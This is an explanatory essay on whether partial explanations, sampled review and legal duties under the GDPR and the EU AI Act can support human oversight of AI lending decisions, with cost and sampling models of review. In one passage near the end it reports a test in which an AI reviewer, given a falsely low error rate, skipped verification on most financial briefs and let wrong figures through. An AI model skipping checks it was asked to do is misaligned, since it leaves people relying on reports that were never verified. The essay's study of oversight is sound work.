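# Can partial explanations support human oversight of AI decisions?

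## What human oversight is for and what a partial explanation leaves out

Human oversight of AI is the set of arrangements that let people notice, correct, stop or answer for what an AI system decides. The most obvious arrangement is per-decision review, in which a person checks each decision before it takes effect. This is slow and expensive, and it cancels much of the benefit of automating. Researchers and regulators have therefore looked for substitutes. One is the partial explanation, a true or purportedly true account of some of what produced a decision. Others involve no explanation and rely on checks of the results, the system as a whole, or a share of the decisions.

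### A million loan applications a month

Suppose a hypothetical lender uses an AI system to decide a million consumer credit applications every month. That scale is plausible. Quartr's *Upstart (UPST) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that the online lending platform Upstart originated 425,356 loans in the first quarter of 2026, 91% of them fully automated. Lenders also receive more applications than they fund.

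*Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) assumes, for illustration, that a human expert needs five minutes per credit decision. At that pace, a million applications would take about 83,000 hours, or a month's work for about 520 people at 160 hours each. Five minutes may well be too low. The closest measured figures are for venture capital applications, in *DealsFlow* (2026). Two analysts sorted 20 applications, taking 44.7 minutes each by hand and 18.9 minutes each when an AI system had already written a report. They spent half of the assisted time verifying and correcting the report. At 18.9 minutes per application, the lender would need nearly 2,000 reviewers to finish in a month, though a start-up is harder to judge than a car loan and 20 applications is a small test.

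Lenders automated loan decisions partly to reduce their need for staff. American mortgage lenders used to hire many underwriters (the staff who decide whether to grant a loan) whenever refinancing boomed. In *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025) trace an early system at the lender Countrywide to a shortage of qualified underwriters. Another reason was to make better decisions. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a large car lender that randomly assigned about 2 million applications to a machine or to human underwriters. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, and the difference in profit was larger for more complex loans. Incentives explain part of the difference. The human underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below a loan-to-value limit of 125%, above which the lender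 imposed extra conditions.

So putting a person back on every decision could cost the lender money in both wages and worse loans. But the experiment compared people with a machine and did not test people reviewing the machine's work. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they had collected more "soft" information, roughly what they know about a borrower that does not fit in a data field, and less when their own interests diverged from the lender's. A reviewer who has information the model lacks is probably worth paying for, but one who spends five minutes rereading the model's inputs may not be.

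### Four purposes, four kinds of information

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify several roles for people in automated decisions, including corrective, resilience, justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles. Here it is enough to distinguish four purposes of oversight: catching individual errors, letting affected people contest a decision, finding systematic faults, and holding someone accountable.

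Suppose the lender's system rejects a nurse's application because it has merged her credit file with that of someone with the same name. To catch the error before the letter goes out, a reviewer needs some cue that distinguishes this refusal from the correct ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. The cues it lists include valid confidence estimates, violations of the field's rules, and mismatches with outside benchmarks. In the nurse's case, checking the credit file against the address on her payslip would help the reviewer more than any explanation of the model's calculations.

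The nurse is better placed than the reviewer in one respect, because she knows her own history and is willing to spend an afternoon on a single case. But she lacks the reason for the refusal and the data behind it. The reason must be specific enough to dispute, and it must have affected the decision; otherwise she could correct the record and still be refused. She also needs someone with the power to reverse the refusal. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) makes this case for applicants with "thin files", whose credit histories are too sparse to assess well. Models that draw on alternative data may judge these applicants more fairly, but may also make mistakes.

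Neither the reviewer nor the nurse could discover that the system refuses night-shift workers twice as often as other equally reliable borrowers, because each refusal may look reasonable on its own. Finding such a fault requires records of many decisions, including the applicants' circumstances and, where possible, what happened later. Gaube and colleagues assign this work to a "systemic" layer of oversight, where staff study aggregate data and retrain or redesign the system. They distinguish it from the real-time layer, where someone corrects single outputs. The lender's records are also incomplete, because it learns whether the people it accepted repaid but never learns whether the people it refused would have.

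Answerability depends less on facts about the model than on who chose it, who set the cut-off, what they knew, and who could have switched it off. *Don't blame me* (2026) sets out the two usual conditions for moral responsibility. The person's action must have led to the outcome, and the person must have understood the situation well enough. In its experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. A clerk at the lender who signs ninety refusals an hour hardly meets either condition. Her signature gives the lender someone to blame, but it doesn't make her answerable for the refusals.

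Many banks do not seem ready to say who would answer for AI decisions. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. While 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, only 18% had fully operational governance processes for AI, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses its limits. SAS and Microsoft sell technology to banks, so they stand to gain if banks' governance appears to lag far behind their plans.

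An overseer also needs more than information. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions: causal power over the outcome, self-control, fitting intentions, and epistemic access, which means knowing what to do and when to do it. An explanation can help with epistemic access, but it doesn't give an overseer the authority to overrule the system or the wish to do so.

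### Why full transparency is rare

Full transparency means being able to see and understand everything that produced a decision. Lenders once came fairly close. *Small Business Loans, Small Banks and a Big Change in Technology* (Feldman, 1997) describes credit scores that came from a "score card", which gave each characteristic of the borrower a numerical weight. Anyone with the card could see how an application led to its score.

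Many current models are far too large for a person to inspect in full. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes a 2022 panel at which the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez compared inspecting such a model to taking a small snapshot of a landscape. The ground in each snapshot may look flat even though the pieces together form a mountain. Someone who read one number a second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to read a model made up of a billion numbers.

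Trade secrecy prevents people from examining a system even when it is small enough to examine. Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from American lenders, published its rules for manual underwriting but kept the rules in its 1990s automated system secret. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that for most applications, a lender using the system saw one of two words, "accept" or "caution". Their account of how lending standards changed relies partly on what lenders told trade journals at the time.

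A company can end the secrecy by publishing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its outputs. Outsiders can then run, probe and test the model, which is very useful to an auditor. But no weight is labelled as the one for missed payments, and in a large network a single fact about the applicant typically affects the result through many weights at once. Publishing the weights therefore provides the access that full transparency requires, but not the understanding.

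The lender could instead go back to a model simple enough to read in full. Doshi-Velez gave accuracy as one reason developers often do not, at least in some fields, and convenience as another. Similarly, 63% of the bankers in Gibson's report would use a model with little or no transparency if it performed better than an explainable one.

### Kinds of partial explanation

A partial explanation describes only part of a decision. Six kinds come up repeatedly in research and practice, and the nurse's refusal can illustrate all of them.

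| Kind | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output | "Existing debt 50%, missed payments 30%, time in job 20%" | How the inputs combine, and whether they are correct |
| Counterfactual explanation: states what change in the input would have changed the decision | "With $2,000 less debt, the loan would have gone through" | Other changes that would have worked as well |
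| Written rationale: gives reasons in prose | "Existing commitments are too high for the sum requested" | Whether these reasons drove the decision |
| Reasoning trace: the text of intermediate steps or actions that a model produces on the way to its answer | "Fetched credit file; computed debt ratio; compared it with policy" | Any computation that never appears as text |
| Confidence score: puts a number on how likely the output is to be right | "Refuse, 83%" | Every reason |
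| Partial account of internals: describes some of the activity inside the model | "A component that responds to missed payments was highly active" | The rest of the network |

Any of them can be wrong about the model as well as incomplete. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output, and explanations from LIME, a well-known feature attribution method, can lack it. Without opening the lender's model, LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour on applications close to the nurse's, and the weights in that formula become the explanation. The formula is separate from the model that refused her and approximates it only for applications close to hers, so the weights may not match what produced the refusal.

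Boris Babic, who spoke on the same panel as Doshi-Velez, thinks this disqualifies such methods. He argued that their rationales are not unique and can shift as new data comes in. He compared them to a court clerk's explanation that a prisoner was refused parole for wearing an orange shirt. Every prisoner the clerk has seen refused may have worn one, but changing shirts would not have won any of them parole. This is a serious objection to giving the nurse a LIME output as advice on what to fix, but it has less force for an auditor. If the formula puts heavy weight on postcodes, the auditor has somewhere to start looking, even if the weight is only roughly right.

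Confidence scores have a similar weakness. A score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the decisions marked 80% are right. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, uses extracted scores to route outputs to reviewers, but warns that these scores describe the routing procedure and have not been validated as measures of confidence in the final answer.

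*CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk system that gives a human reviewer model explanations, a calibrated probability and relevant passages of lending policy as separate pieces of evidence, and leaves the decision to the reviewer. The reviewer has more information than an explanation alone would provide, but a lender that makes a million decisions a month still needs people to read the evidence for each one.

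### Substitutes that do not explain

In sampled review, people check some decisions and draw conclusions about the rest. What they can conclude depends on how those decisions were selected. Feldman describes lenders that approve everyone above one score, refuse everyone below another, and send the applications in between to underwriters. Staff then spend their time on the doubtful cases, but the lender learns nothing about its mistakes outside that band, and the nurse's merged file may have put her far below the lower cut-off. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) combines manual review of a middle band with audits of a sample of the automated decisions. If the lender sent reviewers 50,000 borderline applications and a random 5,000 of the others, review would take about 4,600 hours instead of 83,000, at the assumed five minutes each. The nurse would gain little, since her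 chance of being in the random sample would be about 1 in 190.

AI can also help choose which cases people check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Where both approaches met the error target, review guided by risk alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as review that also used AI flags, if staff needed two and a half minutes per flag. If they needed ten minutes, the median was 4.2 times as much. Some lenders go further and automate the check itself, which gives them a second AI system to oversee. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that AI agents cut the time one bank spent on each compliance review of a small-business loan from between eight and ten hours to less than one.

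An audit is a structured examination of a whole system, usually by someone other than its operator. An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, and might submit pairs of invented applications that differ in a single detail. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals. Babic argued for relying on this kind of scrutiny on the grounds that patients take medicines without understanding the biochemistry, because they trust the regulatory process. The analogy works up to a point, but a lender can retrain its model a week after an audit, whereas a drug keeps its formula after approval.

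A certificate is evidence that lets someone check a result with a simple, trusted procedure, without retracing how it was found. For example, multiplying two numbers confirms that they are factors of a third. The lender can have certificates for parts of its decisions. If its policy bars loans above a set ratio of debt to income, a reviewer can check whether the figures on file break the rule by dividing one by the other. But no such procedure can confirm that the nurse would have defaulted.

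### When reviewers agree too easily

Most of these substitutes still end with a person reviewing an AI's output, and people tend to accept it. Accepting it when it is wrong is called overreliance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two routes to overreliance: automation bias, in which reviewers trust the output and stop forming their own view, and decision fatigue, in which repeated approval requests tire reviewers until they respond by reflex. A large volume of material makes both worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the material persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity. Even a score alone can do harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which participants anchored on a model's score. Their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity in those decisions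 widened.

The usual measure is the detection rate, the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer recognises as wrong. If the lender's system makes 1,000 wrong refusals and reviewers recognise 300, the rate is 30%. The rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to every decision scores 100%. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes research on loan decisions in which evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with the algorithm too often, and improved them when they overrode it mainly where its rationale looked internally inconsistent. This is encouraging for partial explanations, but it covers only one kind of error. A reviewer checking for inconsistency would miss a consistent rationale for refusing the nurse that was based on her namesake's debts.

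The question is therefore which substitute serves which purpose, and with what drawbacks. These include staff hours, wrong decisions that get through, and right ones that reviewers wrongly overturn. It is fair to compare each substitute with per-decision review as tired people actually do it, since a reviewer with five minutes per file would miss some of the errors too.

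## What the law requires people to be told and able to do

The main European rules on automated decisions call for partial explanations, with different parts going to the applicant, the overseer and the authorities. They do not entitle a refused applicant to full transparency or oblige a lender to have a person check every decision before it takes effect. If the lender operates in the European Union, its credit model falls under both the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses.

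| Provision | Who benefits | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The applicant | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision | 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The applicant | A right not to face a purely automated decision with serious effects, with exceptions | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The company using the system | Enough transparency to interpret the output, plus instructions for use | 2 December 2027 for credit models |
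| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer | The means to understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 for credit models |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper; its practical effect is uncertain |

### What a refused applicant can ask for

Article 22, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) summarises it, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on either exception must still let the applicant request a human reviewer, give her side and contest the result. This review happens only after the decision and only if someone asks for it,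 so people who don't know that anything went wrong lose out. If one applicant in a hundred asked and each review took half an hour, the lender would need 5,000 hours of review a month, compared with 83,000 for checking everyone.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that automated scoring is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when another company "draws strongly" on the score to make or end a contract. The court rejected the argument that credit agencies fall outside Article 22 because they only supply a score and someone else decides. Without this ruling, the nurse could have been left without an explanation from either the agency, which never refused her, or the lender, which could not explain her score. The ruling also weakens the defence that a decision was not automated because a clerk signed the letter, though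 companies can still argue about how much reliance counts as "strongly".

SCHUFA left open how much the applicant may learn. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in February 2025. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the firm had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not properly explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing this finding then asked the Court of Justice what the firm must do in practice.

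The Court answered that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data went into the decision and how. The word "actually" means that the description must be faithful as well as clear. If the lender had a language model write the nurse a plausible rationale with no link to the scoring, the letter would presumably fail this requirement, however readable it was. It is less clear whether a LIME explanation would meet it, since LIME only approximates the model.

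A lender does not satisfy the duty to explain by handing over its algorithm. The Court considered that an algorithm alone is not a concise and intelligible explanation, and Arthur Cox notes that a detailed description of every step is not one either.

The Court instead suggested a counterfactual explanation, in which the company tells the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. It said this "could" be appropriate but did not require it. Such an explanation might still help the nurse. If she read in the letter that €2,000 less debt would have secured the loan, and she had no debts, she would know that something was wrong with her file. Arthur Cox adds that the company may also have to hand over personal data it has created itself, such as the credit profile. That could help her more than any explanation, because the profile would include her namesake's debts.

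Dun & Bradstreet had withheld information as a trade secret. The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides what the applicant may see. Member states may not have a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

Arthur Cox, which advises companies, hopes they can reduce the risk of such disclosure by preparing a simple explanation in advance. This is sensible advice, but the applicant cannot check whether the simple explanation matches the system. A judge or regulator could, but only in the few disputes that reach them, and not many people would go to court over €10 a month.

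### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both. The model is "high-risk", a class that includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

Article 13 covers what the deployer learns from the provider. As worded in RGPD's *Article 13*, it requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with complete, correct and clear instructions. How much transparency is enough therefore depends on what the deployer has to do with the output.

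Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and bring the system to a safe stop. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The list does not require overseers to follow how the model reached a particular score, and the text mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account.

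The article requires review of every decision only when a deployer uses remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The article doesn't specify how people must oversee credit decisions. Reviewing borderline cases and a random sample might qualify, and the European Commission's guidelines on these requirements may settle whether it does.

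Awareness of overreliance is probably the weakest item on the list. A clerk who signs ninety refusals an hour may know about automation bias but have no time to guard against it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers, which does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

None of these duties binds the lender yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed high-risk areas, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

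Systems already in use have longer to comply. If the lender puts its model into service in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Lenders retrain their models often, so when the rules start to apply will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

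The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* gives anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output, so a lender cannot avoid it by having a clerk make the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR largely governs fully automated refusals.

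The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article's wording guarantees less. A letter could truthfully tell the nurse that the model supplied a risk score and that the main element was existing debt, without saying whose debt it was.

It is uncertain whether she could use Article 86 today. The article is not in the postponed sections, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are postponed. The exemption for existing systems also refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, so read literally, it would exempt a model already in use from Article 86 until its design changes. In the meantime,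 an applicant whose refusal was fully automated can rely on the GDPR, while one refused by a clerk who was shown a score would have to argue from the SCHUFA ruling.

All these rights concern single decisions, and none would reveal that the system treats one group worse than another. To find such bias, the amended Act relies on access to data. It lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require them to check for it. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. Unlike New York City's law on hiring tools, the articles in the table do not require an outside audit.

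### When a reviewer counts

Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a company can try to avoid it by adding a person who just agrees with the system. Courts and regulators need a way to tell a real reviewer from a token one.

The issue has come up twice in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, after the company deactivated drivers' accounts. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

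In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber's software had blocked some drivers' accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". This happened from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

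Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that the authority also penalised Uber for failing to tell drivers that the decisions were automated. Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

The fine is bigger news, but it was the easier case because nobody reviewed those deactivations at all. The 2023 judgment is more useful to lenders whose clerks review decisions, because it shows that a court will look at what the reviewers did. Hennis, who writes for a training firm, suggests that reviewers should be able to reach a different outcome and should do so often enough to show that they can. They should also see why the system flagged the person, and have the time, training and authority to disagree.

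Of these, the rate at which reviewers overrule the system is the easiest to measure, but it is also easy to misread. Reviewers should rarely overrule a very accurate system, and a company could arrange a few reversals a month for show. If Hennis is right that reviewers must see why the system flagged someone, then meaningful review requires at least a partial explanation, and a score alone would not be enough.

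In a report of 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly said that the "mere presence" of a person does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

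Giving reviewers more information can make their judgment less independent. They can anchor on a score, and a persuasive explanation beside it could make this worse. The lender could have reviewers judge the file before seeing the output, but this would use up much of the time that automation saved.

The committee's recommendations are not law. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline for responding has passed without any commitments.

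### Regulators' doubts, and the case for keeping the duty

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed. Two of these are that systems will stay within the conditions their designers foresaw, and that they will hand over control when they encounter something unusual. Three others are that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have appropriate intentions.

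The other seven, which concern how people and systems work together, are that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a supervised decision is not an automated one, that operators have the authority to decide, that they have a working way to override the system, that people and machines do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system.

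The EDPS objects that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions, while oversight matters most in exceptional ones, and that a coherent explanation can make a flawed model look sound. It cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, whose treatment choices became less accurate when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations.

Yet the same document recommends that systems give operators a clear rationale and a confidence score, and that deployers give affected people explanations good enough for them to challenge a decision. So the EDPS doubts that an explanation will reliably alert a reviewer to an error, but still wants the nurse to have one for her appeal.

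Some of its examples have little to do with explanation. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much support they received. The rules allowed advisers to override the result, but many had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Better explanations of the algorithm's results would not have lifted those managers' restrictions.

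Financial regulators have also questioned relying on a human in the loop. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important. For the lender, this could mean making a senior manager answerable for the model's results instead of having a clerk initial each refusal.

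The duty to involve a person can be defended against most of these criticisms, because it can secure accountability even where reviewers catch few errors. Crick cites the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who hold that a system's behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. The GDPR puts the duty on the organisation that makes the decision, and Hennis points out that a company cannot pass it to a software supplier by contract.

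The duty is also comparatively easy to enforce. According to CNIL, the finding against Uber was based on the absence of human intervention and the effect on drivers' income. The authority can establish both without showing that the software misjudged any particular driver or working out how it calculated suspicion.

But enforcement was slow. The drivers complained in 2020 and the fine came in 2026, about four years after the conduct ended. The duty can also do harm when a company meets it only in form. Crick cites Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that these policies often expect people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

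An overloaded clerk at the lender would provide that reassurance just by signing. To prevent this, a regulator would need more than proof of a signature. It would have to ask the lender how many files each reviewer handles, what reviewers see, and what happens to them when they disagree with the model.

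## Theory: the cost of reviewing every decision and the reach of a sample

### What one review is worth

Whether the lender should have a person check every decision depends partly on error rates and costs. Suppose its system decides wrongly with probability p, and each uncaught error costs L. The reviewer's detection rate, d, is the share of wrong decisions they recognise and correct. The reviewer also overrides a share f of the correct decisions, at a loss of M each time, and every review costs c in staff time.

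Without review, the expected loss per decision is p·L. With review, the lender still loses p·(1−d)·L through errors the reviewer misses. It also loses (1−p)·f·M through wrong overrides, and c in wages. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the net value of reviewing one decision:

p·d·L − (1−p)·f·M − c

Suppose p is 1%, L is $2,000, f is 2%, M is $200 and c is $5, which pays for five minutes at $60 an hour. At a detection rate of 60%, the caught errors are worth $12 per decision, the wrong overrides cost $3.96 and the reviewer's time costs $5, so review gains about $3 per decision. At a detection rate of 14%, the caught errors are worth $2.80 and review loses about $6 per decision. Over a million decisions a month, review would gain about $3 million at the higher rate and lose about $6 million at the lower one. It breaks even at a detection rate of about 45%.

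Even the better reviewers create more errors than they fix. They correct 6,000 of the 10,000 wrong decisions, but overturn 19,800 of the 990,000 correct ones. Review is still worthwhile because a wrong override does a tenth as much harm as an uncaught error.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but assigns the same loss to every kind of error. Review is then worthwhile only if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that the answer is still wrong after review. For the lender, r would be about 2.4%, which is higher than the 1% error rate before review. By this rule, the lender shouldn't use these reviewers even if they worked for free. So whether review is worthwhile can depend on the values of L and M, and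 on whether anyone measures f. Lonkar wants evaluators to record unnecessary corrections separately from missed errors.

The result also depends on whose losses the formula includes. If the lender wrongly refuses the nurse, it may lose the profit on one car loan, but she may lose the job she needs the car for. If the lender enters only its own loss, checking refusals will look like a waste of money. The formula also leaves out the value of her being able to contest the decision and of having someone answer for it, so a review that loses $6 may still be worth requiring by law.

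### What an explanation has to change

An explanation makes a review more valuable if it lowers c or f, or raises d. On the lender's figures, cutting the review from five minutes to three, halving the wrong overrides, or raising the detection rate by ten percentage points would each be worth about $2 per decision. But explanations take time to read, and at a dollar a minute, each extra minute must raise the detection rate by five percentage points to cover its cost. An explanation that makes wrong decisions look convincing could also lower the detection rate, and a fall from 60% to 45% would eliminate the whole gain from reviewing.

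The detection rate depends on how long the reviewer looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an existing error. If κ is five minutes, a five-minute review finds 63% of errors, and finding 90% takes eleven and a half minutes. If an explanation halved κ by directing the reviewer to the right part of the file, a five-minute review would find 86%.

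In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the error rate and weighs checking time against losses will check less as the AI improves. In Lijo's example, a caught error takes ten minutes to repair and a missed one loses ten hours. The best checking time is about 12 minutes if 10% of the AI's drafts are wrong and about 4 minutes if 2% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. The better AI saves time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking stops being worthwhile. Fewer errors get through when they are easier to find, so a good explanation could improve the finished work where a more accurate model would not.

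Reviewers who overestimate the AI will check too little. Lijo tested this by having an AI model review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model looked something up for all 40 briefs and let no errors through. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 of 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A third group's instructions also said to treat the 3% as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews in that group, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. The test used one AI reviewer, whose instructions specified the costs, so it is weak evidence about people. Still, it shows why a lender shouldn't treat d as a fixed property of its staff.

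The cost of a review can vary too, because time spent on one file delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the cost and derives a level of risk below which a draft isn't worth checking. That level rises with the cost of delay, so a backlog can make it sensible to let riskier cases through unchecked.

### How much a clean sample rules out

If all decisions look equally risky beforehand, reviewing each one has the same value, so the lender should review all of them or none. The statistician W. E. Deming derived a similar rule for inspecting manufactured parts. Papadakis, who supervised work on inspection in manufacturing, found that practice matched the rule in the cases he examined, and that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every part, but in several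 of Papadakis's examples they had not reached that point after a long time.

Deming's rule assumes that the factory monitors its process continuously. A lender that reviewed no decisions would not notice if its error rate rose from 1% to 4%. At 4%, even reviewers with a 14% detection rate would be worth paying for. The lender could monitor its error rate by checking a random sample. Checking 3,000 of the month's million decisions would cost $15,000, compared with $5 million for checking all of them.

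Suppose a fault affects a fraction q of decisions. A random sample of n decisions contains no cases of the fault with probability (1−q)^n, so it contains at least one with probability 1−(1−q)^n. If reviewers recognise only a share d of the cases they see, they recognise at least one with probability 1−(1−q·d)^n. The table applies this to a sample of 3,000.

| Frequency of the fault | Cases per million decisions | Chance of recognising one, d = 100% | d = 60% | d = 14% |
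|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 83% | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 26% | 16% | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The same expression gives an upper limit on q when a sample is clean. Setting (1−q)^n equal to 5% and solving for q gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

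After 3,000 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the fault's frequency is about 0.1%. If the true frequency were higher, a sample of this size would be clean less than 5% of the time. A frequency of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 wrong decisions a month.

A fault that affects one decision in 100,000 would harm ten people a month and have only a 3% chance of appearing in the sample. To have a 95% chance of sampling an affected decision, the lender would have to check about 300,000 decisions, which would take 25,000 hours. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that ruling out some rare and serious failures would take more cases than a deployment will ever produce. In Jarmak's view, a spotless record in such cases cannot justify giving the system more autonomy.

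If reviewers catch only a fraction d of errors, the bound for n clean cases rises to roughly 3/(n·d). With 3,000 clean cases, it rises from 0.1% to 0.17% at a detection rate of 60%, and to 0.71% at 14%. Restoring the 0.1% bound would take 5,000 clean cases at 60% and about 21,400 at 14%. Vets face the same problem when they use a test that misses some infections to show that a herd is free of disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas that allow for such tests. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test.

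A single detection rate can also hide faults that reviewers never recognise. If the screen shows only the model's inputs, nobody will spot that the nurse's file contains someone else's debts. For that fault d is zero, so a clean sample of any size can't rule it out. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly says that when a drug trial reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

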